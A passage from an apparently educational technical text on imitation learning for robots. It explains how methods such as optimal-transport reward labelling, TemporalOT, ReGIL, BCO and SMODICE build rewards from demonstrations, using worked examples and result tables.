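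GSR has the same effect as assigning a reward of −1 per step and then running offline reinforcement learning, including stitching trajectories together, but it calculates the values by searching a graph. It doesn't train a network on its own value estimates, so it avoids the overestimates that occur in Q-learning. Yin and Abbeel compared GSR with behavioral cloning and IQL on a real robot arm, using the same kind of policy network for all three. Each success rate is an average over three training runs, with 30 trials per run.

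| Task | Cloning | IQL | GSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cylinder | 58% | 82% | 95% |
| Scooping with a spoon | 63% | 67% | 81% |
| Tying a rubber band | 57% | 57% | 86% |
| Picking up a nut with tweezers | 48% | 46% | 76% |

Successful tweezer runs were also faster with GSR, taking about 30 seconds compared with 41 for the cloned policy. Building the graph and computing the weights usually added less than ten minutes to the training time. Yin and Abbeel inspected the weights and found that GSR had given lower weights to moves that led to a failure, but not to moves that recovered from one. This is sensible because a robot that has dropped the nut should learn to pick it up again.

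The graph has its own weakness, because the edges between recordings depend on a threshold for how alike two states must be. If the threshold is too loose, GSR connects states that are far apart, and the shortest path takes a shortcut that doesn't exist. If it is too strict, few recordings connect and the path lengths are misleading. Yin and Abbeel suggest looking at the edges at different thresholds and choosing the loosest threshold with an acceptable rate of obvious errors.

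The mug archive doesn't meet GSR's conditions, because most of its attempts fail and nobody has marked the successes. The laboratory could connect only the last frame of the demonstration to the goal and link similar frames in the archive to it. Every value would then depend on those links, and therefore on the same judgement of what counts as near that SEABO needs for its rewards.

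## Rewards from matching whole trajectories, and the role of order in time

A robot can earn a reward for being near the demonstration without doing the task. If the gripper moves to the first recorded position and stays there, every step is close to an expert state and earns almost the highest reward, although the mug never leaves the table. SEABO also compares next states, but this barely helps, because successive states in a recording are nearly the same.

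A stricter rule scores the run as a whole. It pairs the states of the run with those of the demonstration so that each expert state is matched with its full share of the run's states. If the gripper never leaves the first position, some of its states must still be paired with the last position, and the distance between them lowers the score. *Optimal transport* is the problem of finding such a pairing with the smallest total distance.

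### Piles of dirt and holes

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) compares the agent's states to piles of dirt and the expert's states to holes. If the run has $T$ states and the demonstration has $T_e$, each pile contains $1/T$ of the dirt and each hole has room for $1/T_e$.

The *cost matrix* $C$ lists the distance from every pile to every hole, $C_{ij}=c(s_i,s^e_j)$. A *coupling* $\mu$ is a table of the same size, in which $\mu_{ij}$ is the amount of dirt that goes from pile $i$ to hole $j$. It must satisfy the *marginal constraints*,

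$$\sum_j\mu_{ij}=\frac1T,\qquad \sum_i\mu_{ij}=\frac1{T_e},$$

which mean that all the dirt leaves its pile and every hole ends up exactly full. The optimal coupling $\mu^*$ is the one with the lowest total cost, $\sum_{ij}C_{ij}\mu_{ij}$. This lowest cost is the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance), which Noise-Guided Transport estimates with a neural network. Here the computer works it out directly from the two lists of states.

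Each agent state then gets a reward equal to minus its own share of the cost:

$$r_i=-\sum_j C_{ij}\,\mu^*_{ij}.$$

The rewards of a run add up to minus the distance, so without discounting a higher return means a closer match.

In the example of the gripper on a rail, suppose a demonstration has only two states, 0 and 2, and a run visits 0 and 0.2. Pairing 0 with 0 and 0.2 with 2 gives a total distance of 1.8, and the opposite pairing gives 2.2, so the first is optimal. The state 0.2 has to pair with 2, at a distance of 1.8, because the agent's other state is paired with the nearer demonstration state, 0.

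A second run visits 0.2 and 2. This time 0.2 pairs with 0, at a distance of 0.2. Each state holds half the mass, so the reward for being at 0.2 is −0.1, compared with −0.9 in the first run. A rule that matched each state to its nearest example would give 0.2 the same reward in both runs.

The first run scores badly because it never goes near 2. To reach a total cost of zero, a run must cover the whole demonstration and spend the same share of its time in each place as the expert did. But the reward then no longer depends on the state alone. If the archive contains both runs, the state 0.2 appears with two different labels, and the state doesn't determine which one applies.

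### Sinkhorn's algorithm

With 1,000 states on each side, the coupling has a million entries, and an exact solution can take too long. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, therefore solve a slightly blurred version of the problem:

$$\min_\mu\;\sum_{ij}C_{ij}\,\mu_{ij}-\varepsilon H(\mu),\qquad H(\mu)=-\sum_{ij}\mu_{ij}\log\mu_{ij}.$$

The *entropy* $H$ is large when each pile goes to many holes, so $\varepsilon$ sets how much the coupling spreads the dirt. The solution has a convenient form,

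$$\mu_{ij}=u_i\,K_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon},$$

with one unknown factor $u_i$ for each pile and one factor $v_j$ for each hole. Instead of a million unknowns, there are 2,000. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts with every $v_j=1$ and updates the two sets of factors in turn:

$$u_i\leftarrow\frac{1/T}{\sum_jK_{ij}v_j},\qquad v_j\leftarrow\frac{1/T_e}{\sum_iK_{ij}u_i}.$$

The first update rescales each row of the coupling so that its pile is emptied exactly. This leaves some holes overfilled and others underfilled. The second update rescales the columns so that each hole is exactly full, which makes the rows wrong again, but by less. For the run that visited 0 and 0.2, with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the coupling changes as follows.

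| Stage | 0 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 0.2 to 0 | 0.2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows rescaled | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| Columns rescaled | 0.253 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0.343 |
| After the second round | 0.298 | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.301 |
| Final values | 0.299 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.299 |
| Exact solution, without entropy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With this much blurring, only 60 per cent of the dirt at 0.2 goes to the far hole, and its reward is about −0.58 instead of −0.9. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the share rises to 98 per cent. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a sharper coupling but usually takes more rounds.

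### Pairing states as the run unfolds

The optimal coupling depends on the whole run, so it can't provide a reward until the run is over. For online learning, Dadashi and colleagues avoid this wait with a greedy version called PWIL. In its standard form, PWIL compares state-action pairs, so it needs the expert's actions.

At each step, PWIL moves the new pile into the nearest hole that still has room. If the hole fills up, PWIL removes it from the list and takes the remaining dirt to the next nearest hole. When the run and the demonstration have the same length, this amounts to finding the nearest unused expert pair and crossing it off. The distance times the amount of dirt gives the step's cost $c_i$, and the reward is

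$$r_i=\alpha\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\,T\,c_i}{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|+|\mathcal A|}}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of state and action dimensions. The factor $T$ cancels the size of the pile. On all six simulated bodies, Dadashi and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 5.

Suppose the demonstration visits positions 0, 1 and 2, and the gripper stays at 0. The gripper's first step pairs with 0, its second with 1 and its third with 2, so its reward falls at each step. The nearest-example rule would give the full reward at every step.

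A greedy choice can force a worse pairing later. Suppose the demonstration has states at 0 and 2, and the agent visits 0.9 and then 0. PWIL pairs 0.9 with 0, which is slightly nearer than 2, so the agent's second state has to pair with 2. The distances add up to 2.9, compared with 1.1 for the best pairing. The greedy total can never be lower than the optimal one, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the true distance. In the experiments, this bound stayed close to the true distance.

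Dadashi and colleagues also ran PWIL with no limit on how many times each demonstrated example could be matched, which turns it into a nearest-example rule. Performance dropped significantly on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. This is good evidence that coverage matters for an agent that explores, because it has a million steps in which to discover that it can earn reward by staying near a few examples.

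PWIL's most striking result was on Humanoid, where its average return exceeded 7,000 from a single demonstration thinned to every twentieth step. According to Dadashi and colleagues, the body runs at that level, whereas earlier work had considered the task solved at 5,000, when it only stands. DAC, a relative of GAIL, performed poorly on Humanoid even after an exhaustive search for good settings. But DAC needed less practice than PWIL on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher (a simple two-joint arm), and it performed better in the end on Reacher.

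PWIL's success also depends partly on two other design choices. Before training, Dadashi and colleagues fill the learner's memory with expert pairs, each given the maximum reward, much as SQIL does. Leaving this step out clearly hurt performance on Walker2d and Ant. They also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. With plain Euclidean distance, performance fell significantly on every body except Hopper, so the choice of units matters as much for PWIL as for nearest neighbours.

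### Pairing finished runs in an archive

In an offline archive every trajectory is already complete, so the matching doesn't have to be greedy. For each trajectory, Luo and colleagues' method, OTR (optimal transport reward labelling), computes the cosine distances between its states and the expert's, finds the coupling with Sinkhorn's algorithm and uses it to assign rewards. It then squashes the rewards with an exponential and rescales them. OTR doesn't use the expert's actions. On a graphics card, it labels a million transitions in about a minute, and training IQL afterwards takes about 20 minutes.

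OTR's main result in 2023 was that one demonstration could nearly replace the true rewards. On D4RL's nine locomotion datasets, IQL scored a total of 685.5 with OTR's reward labels from one demonstration and 692.4 with the true rewards, averaged over ten training runs. With labels from ten demonstrations, IQL scored 694.3.

OTR's gains and losses partly cancel in the totals. On the medium data for Hopper, OTR scored 78.7 and beat the true rewards by 12.5 points, much as SEABO did. Across the other eight datasets, its combined score was about 19 points below that of the true rewards. Its largest losses were on the medium-replay data, where it scored 84.8 against 94.7 on Hopper and 66.0 against 73.8 on Walker2d.

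When there are several demonstrations, OTR compares each archive trajectory with each demonstration and keeps the reward labels from the comparison that gives the highest total. *Leveraging Optimal Transport for Enhanced Offline Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotic Environments* (Zare, Kebria and Khosravi, 2023) uses the same rule for a simulated surgical camera that must follow a moving cube, with ten scripted demonstrations and 100 unlabelled runs.

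SEABO's higher total with the same learner and a controlled comparison by Dong and colleagues both suggest that coverage matters less offline. This is probably because an offline learner stays close to the behaviour in its data. If hardly any runs in the data stop at an expert state and wait there, the learner has little opportunity to exploit the loophole that hurt PWIL's nearest-example variant.

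### Three paths

A coupling matches the states an agent visits but ignores when it visits them. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating a run as a "bag of states". Suppose the expert on the rail goes from 0 to 1 to 2. The table gives the average cost per step of three agent paths under three rules. The last rule compares the agent's state at each step with the expert's state at the same step.

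| Agent's path | Nearest example | Transport | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest-example rule can't tell them apart. Transport penalises the agent that stays at 0 but gives a perfect score to the one that makes the whole journey backwards, which for the mug would mean picking it up from the shelf and putting it on the table. Only the step-by-step rule penalises both of these agents.

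Dong and colleagues write all three rules in a common form,

$$\hat r(s_i)=-\sum_j w_{ij}\,c(s_i,s^e_j),$$

and the rules differ only in the weights $w_{ij}$. The nearest-example rule puts all the weight on the closest expert state, transport uses $\mu^*_{ij}$, and the step-by-step rule puts all the weight on $j=i$.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a transport problem can account for order through the objects it pairs, the cost function, or restrictions on the coupling. The first option is to pair transitions instead of states. The expert's transitions are (0, 1) and (1, 2), and those of the reversed path are (2, 1) and (1, 0). The lowest average cost of pairing them is about 1.41, compared with 0 for pairing states. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) defines its reward on such transitions, without actions. The difference is large in this example because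 the expert moves a whole unit per step. If a robot moves a millimetre per step, a transition and its reverse are only a millimetre or so apart, and the effect almost disappears.

### TemporalOT's window and mask

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, change both the cost and the coupling. (This is a different Fu from the first author of D4RL.) Their method, TemporalOT, is for online learning and compares camera images, which a fixed pretrained network first turns into lists of numbers. It replaces the distance between two images with the average distance between two short sequences:

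$$\hat c(o_i,o^e_j)=\frac1{k_c}\sum_{h=0}^{k_c-1}c(o_{i+h},o^e_{j+h}).$$

Here $o_i$ is the agent's image at step $i$, and $k_c$ is the length of the sequences. In the example, the reversed agent's two-step sequences are (2, 1) and (1, 0), and the expert's are (0, 1) and (1, 2). The average distance between any agent sequence and any expert sequence is 1, so the reversed path's distance from the expert's is now 1 per sequence instead of 0.

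TemporalOT also restricts which steps can pair with each other. A *mask* allows agent step $i$ to pair only with expert steps at most $k_m$ away:

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }|i-j|\le k_m,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The only change to Sinkhorn's algorithm is to multiply each $K_{ij}$ by $M_{ij}$. Forbidden entries start at zero and remain zero after rescaling. With $k_m=0$, the coupling becomes the step-by-step rule. With $k_m=1$, the reversed path still has a transport cost of 4/3, because the agent's first step can't pair with the expert's last. With $k_m=2$, a three-step path has no forbidden pairs.

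In the main experiments, $k_c$ is 3 and $k_m$ is 10, so the agent's step 60 can pair with expert steps 50 to 70. Fu and colleagues tested nine Meta-World tasks with two video demonstrations and a goal that moved between episodes. The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Nine-task average | Basketball | Stick-push | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (sparse) | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
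| Transport, $\gamma=0.99$ | 27.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 |
| Transport, $\gamma=0.9$ | 35.5 | 76.6 | 48.8 | 7.0 |
| ADS | 35.9 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| TemporalOT, $\gamma=0.9$ | 61.1 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 8.4 |

ADS uses plain optimal transport and adjusts the discount factor as the agent makes progress. Behaviour cloning averaged only 2.5 per cent, although it had the expert's actions.

The second and third rows differ only in the discount factor, yet success on Basketball rises from 0 to 76.6 per cent. A low discount factor makes the learner concentrate on the next few rewards, which seems to help on tasks where the arm must first pick something up. TemporalOT should therefore be compared with transport at $\gamma=0.9$, over which it gains about 26 points on average. Removing either the mask or the window lowered performance. The mask mattered more for opening a door, and the window more for pushing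 with a stick.

Medium values of the window length $k_c$ and the mask width $k_m$ worked best. A long window includes steps that have little to do with the current one. A narrow mask shows the agent too little of the demonstration, while a wide one reduces the method to plain optimal transport. Fu and colleagues also tried centring the mask on the expert image, from the current step or earlier, that was most similar to the agent's current image. This did slightly better than the fixed diagonal.

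Getting the order right doesn't help if the image features leave out the object. In one task, the arm had to put a brown block into a hole, but it often copied the expert's motion and reached the target without the block. Fu and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network missed the block because its colour was close to the table's.

### Fixed segments

The Seg-Match rule of Dong and colleagues needs no coupling. It divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the run has steps, and compares step $t$ only with the $t$-th segment. If $T_e$ divided by $T$ gives $q$ with remainder $l$, each segment has $q$ expert states and the first $l$ segments get one more. Segment $t$ therefore ends at expert state

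$$b_t=qt+\min(l,t),$$

and starts right after the end of the one before it (with $b_0=0$). The reward is minus the distance to the closest state in the segment:

$$\hat r(s_t)=-\min_{b_{t-1}<j\le b_t}c(s_t,s^e_j).$$

For a run of 4 steps and a demonstration of 10, the segments are states 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10. If both have the same length, each segment is one state and the rule becomes the step-by-step comparison. If the run is longer than the demonstration, the rule compares the extra steps with the expert's last state.

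Seg-Match's computation grows linearly with trajectory length, while optimal transport needs a table of distances that grows with the square of the length. For two trajectories of 1,000 steps each, Seg-Match computes 1,000 distances, while optimal transport computes a million and also runs the Sinkhorn iterations.

Both TemporalOT and Seg-Match assume that the agent and expert move at similar speeds, and TemporalOT does worse when the demonstration runs several times faster. Seg-Match handles an agent that is faster than the expert better than one that is slower. If the demonstration has 400 steps and the agent finishes the same motion in 200, the segments stretch to fit. If the demonstration has 200 steps and the agent takes 400, the segments don't stretch, so at step 200 Seg-Match compares an agent halfway through the task with the finished task.

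Stretching can misalign runs that end early. Suppose the robot drops the mug at step 50 and the recording stops there. If the demonstration has 200 steps, stretching spreads the 50 steps over all 200, so step 25 is compared with expert states 97 to 100, even if the robot had moved at exactly the expert's pace until the drop. This can't happen when all runs have the same fixed length, as in the Meta-World tests.

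### Labels that depend on the future

In plain transport, the reward for a step also depends on everything that happens later in the run. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with two runs that share their first two steps and then diverge. The shared steps receive different rewards in the two runs. They suspect that this makes training less stable, because value estimation relies on the same state and action earning the same reward.

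The mask reduces the influence of distant steps but doesn't remove it, because TemporalOT still solves for one coupling over the whole run. Its window also extends two steps ahead. An online learner also stores old transitions, whose rewards came from the couplings of old runs. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* shows that these rewards no longer add up to the current policy's distance from the expert. They still give an upper bound on that distance, so the old data remain usable, but the bound becomes looser.

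PWIL's greedy pairing depends on everything earlier in the episode, but not on the future. Whether the expert state at 1 is still available depends on where the agent has been, and a learner given only the current state lacks that information.

### Warping time

*Dynamic time warping* is a standard technique for comparing two recordings of the same thing that run at uneven speeds. It keeps the order of events but lets either sequence pause. *ReGIL* (retrieval-guided imitation learning; Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot online from camera images and one demonstration with recorded actions. It uses dynamic time warping to compute a reward from the last few observations alone.

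At each step, ReGIL looks up where the agent is in the demonstration:

1. It finds the five expert images most similar to the current one, using features from a frozen pretrained network called DINOv3.
2. Of these five, it takes the one that comes latest in the demonstration and ignores everything after it.
3. It aligns the agent's last five images with the remaining part of the demonstration.

Taking the latest of the five most similar images favours progress over an earlier moment that merely looks similar. In a separate test, ReGIL's average success rate fell from 50 to 42.5 per cent when it used only the most similar image.

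The alignment uses *subsequence* dynamic time warping, in which the agent's images may match any stretch of the demonstration. Let $c(i,j)$ be the squared distance between the agent's $i$-th recent image and the expert's $j$-th. The algorithm fills a table $D$ from the top left. The top row, $D(0,j)$, is all zeros, the rest of the first column is infinite, and every other entry is

$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1),\,D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

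The three options in the minimum are to advance along only the agent's trajectory, only the expert's, or both, never going backward in either. The row of zeros lets the match begin anywhere in the demonstration, and the smallest number in the last row shows where it ends.

On the rail, suppose the agent's recent positions are 0, 0 and 1, because it hesitated at the start, and the expert's path is 0, 1, 2. With plain distances instead of squared ones, the table is:

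| Agent's position | Expert at 0 | Expert at 1 | Expert at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest number in the last row is 0, under "Expert at 1". The warping matches both of the agent's zeros with the expert's single zero, so the hesitation adds no penalty. A step-by-step comparison would have given it a penalty of 2/3 per step.

The reward is minus the alignment cost, divided by the number of images in the agent's window. With $H=4$ earlier images, the divisor is 5:

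$$r_{t+1}=-\frac{1}{H+1}\,\min_j D(H+1,j).$$

This reward is available immediately because it doesn't depend on future observations, and the same five images always produce the same reward. The search and alignment take about 2 milliseconds per step and the image network takes about 30, which is fast enough for the robot to work at the speed of its camera.

Under this rule, the reversed path 2, 1, 0 receives a penalty of 2/3 per step. The motionless path 0, 0, 0 receives no penalty, because all three positions can match the expert's first state. Ordinary time warping would penalise it, because it matches both sequences from beginning to end, but this requires a finished run. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent that replays the demonstration perfectly gets the maximum reward at every step. By the same formula, so does an agent that moves to any point of the demonstration and stops there.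 The reward penalises doing things in the wrong order but doesn't by itself require progress, so another part of ReGIL has to make the agent advance.

### Where ReGIL's progress comes from

ReGIL begins training with a warm-up phase that uses no learned policy. At each step, the robot executes the action the expert recorded at the matching point of the demonstration, much as VINN does. Successful episodes go into a *success buffer*, which initially contains only the demonstration. A person or a test must judge whether each episode succeeded, information that the other methods in this section don't use.

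After the warm-up, the policy takes over and trains on the alignment reward with TD3, a standard online learner. A behaviour-cloning term keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the success buffer. This term's weight falls to zero over time, after which the policy learns from the reward alone.

On simulated tasks from Meta-World and LIBERO (household tasks for a robot arm), ReGIL usually learned faster than TemporalOT and reached a higher success rate. The exception was hammering, where the warm-up collected about 460 successful steps, compared with 1,700 to 3,200 on the other Meta-World tasks. Without replay of expert actions, training failed on LIBERO and was slower on Meta-World.

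Zhang and colleagues changed only the reward, keeping the same warm-up. Cosine similarity to a single retrieved image did much worse than both the alignment reward and TemporalOT's reward. The alignment reward did better than TemporalOT's on Meta-World and about as well on LIBERO. So comparing short sequences instead of single images seems to matter more than how they are aligned. The choice of image network can matter even more. In the separate test of settings, replacing DINOv3 with CLIP reduced success on LIBERO from 47 per cent to under 2 per cent.

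The real-robot experiments had three tasks: reaching a target, inserting a plug into a cup and opening a box. Each task had one demonstration and at most about an hour of online training, including time to reset the scene. The table gives success rates over 60 trials per column, 20 for each task, first with the target where it was in the demonstration and then with it moved by up to several centimetres.

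| Method | Same target | Random target |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning from the demonstration | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without replay | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Replay, then cloning the success buffer | 96.7% | 68.3% |
| ReGIL | 96.7% | 80.0% |

The third method has no reinforcement learning stage and never uses the reward. With random targets, it succeeded in 41 of 60 trials, and ReGIL succeeded in 48. The $p$-value for this difference is 0.144, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven if the two methods were equally good. The reward may well help, but these trials don't establish that it does. They also don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

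By contrast, replaying the expert's recorded actions and cloning the successful replays raised the success rate from 40.0 to 68.3 per cent without any reward. The second method, which trained on the alignment reward without replay, succeeded in only three more random-target trials than plain cloning. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from the expert's recorded actions and a judgement of which replays had worked. Video-only demonstrations have no recorded actions to replay, and Zhang and colleagues leave them to future work.

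## Learning when the expert's actions are not recorded

If the expert's actions aren't recorded, a laboratory cannot replay them, as ReGIL does, or clone them. It would also need the actions to settle some questions about the reward.

### What the actions would have revealed

Suppose that at the end of the task the arm holds the mug against the back wall of the shelf. It can press with a torque $u$ of 2 units or of 10. The wall doesn't move, so the next state is the same in both cases. Here are two possible rewards for each step of contact:

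$$r_{\text{contact}}=1,\qquad r_{\text{effort}}=1-0.01u^2 .$$

The contact reward gives 1 for either press. The effort reward gives 0.96 for the gentle press and 0 for the hard one. If the recording includes torques and shows the operator pressing hard, the effort reward isn't feasible, because she could have gotten a higher reward by pressing gently. A recording of states alone looks the same whichever torque she used, so more recordings of this kind wouldn't help determine how hard she pressed.

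A rule that compares only states also gives every press in the archive the same reward. The learner then gets no extra reward for pressing gently, even if the operator always did.

Random outcomes can also hide which action the expert took. Suppose a grasp fails one time in ten and leaves the arm and the mug exactly where they were. If only states are recorded, a failed grasp looks the same as a decision to wait.

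### When two successive states are enough

On the rail, let the action be the distance to move, so that $s'=s+a$. If the gripper moves from 0 to 0.3, its action must have been 0.3. More generally, a record of states contains the same information as a record of states and actions if the world is deterministic and different actions in the same state always lead to different next states. Any reward $r(s,a)$ can then be written as a function of $(s,s')$.

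Most tasks lie between the wall and the rail, and the loss has a measurable size. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$, and it is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Write $\mu^\pi$ and $\mu^E$ for the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures. If both act in the same world,

$$D\big(\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\mu^E(s,a)\big)=D\big(\mu^\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\mu^E(s,s')\big)+\mathbb E_{\mu^\pi}\Big[D\big(\mu^\pi(a\mid s,s')\,\|\,\mu^E(a\mid s,s')\big)\Big].$$

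The left side compares states and actions, as GAIL does, and the middle term compares only pairs of successive states. The expectation at the end, the *inverse dynamics disagreement*, measures how differently the agent and the expert choose among actions that produce the same motion. Burnwal and colleagues cite work that identifies it as the gap between GAIL and the version of GAIL that doesn't use actions.

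If the operator presses gently nine times in ten and the agent does so half the time, the disagreement for that pair of states is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx0.51$, although the mug behaves the same way in both cases. The disagreement is always 0 on the rail.

### The price of finding the right action

Even if a pair of consecutive states determines the action, the learner must still find out which action it was. Suppose a deterministic task has 20 steps and four possible actions at each step, where one action leads to the expert's next state and the other three end the run. A learner that has the expert's actions can copy them and succeed on its first attempt. If it has only the states, it must try actions at each step and rule out those that don't lead to the expert's next state. In the worst case, this takes three failures per step, or 60 failed runs.

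A learner needs many more trials when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action leads to the expert's next state with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. A standard statistical test needs almost 400 trials of each action to tell them apart reliably (at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power), and this covers only one decision in one state.

An agent that can practise should therefore try actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. Burnwal and colleagues describe a method that does this by learning to predict the next state and giving the agent extra reward for going where the prediction is uncertain. An offline learner can't try new actions. If its dataset never shows how to get directly from one expert state to the next, even a perfect reward function won't reveal the missing action, though the dataset may contain an indirect route.

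### Comparing states, or pairs of states

The simplest way to handle missing actions is to leave them out of the comparison with the expert. When actions are missing, SEABO searches for the nearest expert pair $(s,s')$, while OTR needs no change because it does not use actions. GAIfO, the observation-only version of GAIL, trains its classifier on pairs of successive states.

Comparing single states is riskier because it ignores the direction of travel, as with the reversed path on the rail. In an example from Burnwal and colleagues, an imitator that circles anticlockwise visits every point as often as a clockwise expert, and only comparing pairs of states tells them apart. The problem mostly goes away if the state includes velocity, as it does for D4RL's simulated bodies. But single states are the more sensible target when a robot is too slow to reproduce a fast expert's steps but can still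 visit the same places.

### Filling in the missing actions

Instead of doing without the actions, the laboratory can guess them. *Behaviour cloning from observation* (BCO), a method from 2018, works as follows:

1. The robot moves around under any exploratory policy and records $(s,a,s')$.
2. A network $f$ learns to predict the action from the two states. This is an *inverse dynamics model*.
3. The network fills in an action $\tilde a=f(s_e,s'_e)$ for each pair of successive expert states.
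4. A policy learns to predict $\tilde a$ from $s_e$, as in ordinary cloning.

The laboratory can skip the exploration because its archive already contains actions. For the mug pressed against the wall, the model cannot determine the torque, but its estimate does not harm the motion. Ambiguity can be harmful, however, when a wrist can reach the same position by turning half a circle to the left or to the right. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the two, which is no turn at all.

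Filling in the missing actions does not fix the other weaknesses of cloning. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested BCO with one expert trajectory on four simulated bodies and measured an average normalised score of 12.9. Cloning with the expert's real actions scored 4.6, so the missing actions were evidently not the main difficulty with so little data.

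A further problem arises if the robot can't perform the demonstrated motion at all, because then no correct action exists. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, study this in demonstrations that people give with a hand-held gripper. Motion-capture cameras record the gripper's pose, but there are no robot commands to record. Their method, FABCO, extends BCO with a check. After the inverse model has filled in a command, a forward model predicts the pose $\tilde p_{t+1}$ to which that command would take the robot. The feasibility of the step depends on how close this comes to the demonstrated pose $p_{t+1}$:

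$$f_t=\frac16\sum_{d=1}^{6}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\tilde p_{t+1,d}-p_{t+1,d}|}{\sigma_f}\right).$$

The sum runs over three position and three orientation coordinates, and $\sigma_f$ sets how much error counts as large. If a person moves the gripper 3 cm along one position coordinate in one tick and the robot can move it only 1 cm, that coordinate scores $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ when $\sigma_f$ is 1 cm. If the other five coordinates match perfectly, the step scores 0.86.

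During training, FABCO ignores steps that score below 0.7 and drops a whole demonstration if ten or more such steps occur in a row. The 3 cm step would pass. Even a step that is far off in one coordinate can pass, because the other five contribute 0.83 to the score if they are accurate.

FABCO also reports the scores to the demonstrator. A screen shows the finished motion in colours that indicate feasibility, and the handle vibrates during a motion the robot couldn't follow. Takahashi and colleagues tested this with 15 people, five for each kind of feedback. Each person gave 30 demonstrations of inserting a peg and eight of tracing a circle, first without feedback and then again with it. The table gives the robot's success rates.

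| Feedback | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
|---|---|---|
| None (BCO) | 0% | 26.7% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Since everyone started without feedback, practice may account for part of the improvement. Better demonstrations matter far more here than filtering out bad steps. With all the demonstrations from the group that had both kinds of feedback, switching off the filter lowered the success rate only from 90 to 88 per cent on the peg task and did not change it on the circle task.

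When training used only the first half of those demonstrations, the filter did help, raising success from 32 to 76 per cent on the peg and from 36 to 64 per cent on the circle. That half contained less data than the full set and came from people who were still adjusting to the feedback. If the operator has left, a laboratory can use only the filter.

### Matching where the expert goes

Offline methods can also aim directly at the expert's occupancy measure, which for single states is

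$$\mu^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s).$$

A policy's occupancy is the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier steps counting for more. SMODICE and LobsDICE, both from 2022, search for a policy whose occupancy matches the expert's and take the actions from the archive. "DICE" stands for *distribution correction estimation*, because the methods estimate how to reweight the archive to resemble the expert's data.

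SMODICE compares single states. Let $\mu^U$ be the archive's occupancy. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu^U(s)$ inside the logarithm splits the divergence from the expert in two:

$$D\big(\mu^\pi(s)\,\|\,\mu^E(s)\big)=-\,\mathbb E_{\mu^\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\mu^E(s)}{\mu^U(s)}\right]+D\big(\mu^\pi(s)\,\|\,\mu^U(s)\big).$$

The logarithm of the density ratio now acts as a reward, $R(s)=\log\big(\mu^E(s)/\mu^U(s)\big)$. A state that makes up 2 per cent of expert states and 1 per cent of archive states has a reward of $\ln2\approx0.69$. If it made up only 0.1 per cent of expert states, its reward would be about −2.3. A classifier that separates expert states from archive states can estimate the ratio, much as in ORIL.

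The remaining divergence keeps the policy close to the archive, but it doesn't yet involve actions. SMODICE replaces it with the divergence between state-action distributions, which is never smaller. The method therefore minimises an upper bound on the original mismatch, which amounts to

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\mu^\pi}[R(s)]-D\big(\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\mu^U(s,a)\big).$$

For example, suppose the arm can put the mug on the shelf or on the table. The operator's recordings end at the shelf 90 per cent of the time, and the archive's attempts do so 20 per cent. The ratios are $0.9/0.2=4.5$ for the shelf and $0.1/0.8=0.125$ for the table. If we clone the archive but weight each action by the ratio for the state it leads to, the shelf gets $0.2\times4.5=0.9$ and the table gets $0.8\times0.125=0.1$. The clone then matches the operator's behaviour using only actions from the archive.

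In a longer task, the method can't reweight each step separately, because a policy can only be in a state as often as it arrives there. This condition, the *Bellman flow constraint*, holds for every state. Attaching a price $V(s)$ to each constraint gives the solution

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\mu^*(s,a)}{\mu^U(s,a)}\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]-V(s)\Big).$$

The prices behave like state values. An action gets a large weight if it leads somewhere better than expected, even if the current state earns little, so good pieces of failed attempts can still count. To find $V$, the method minimises a single function,

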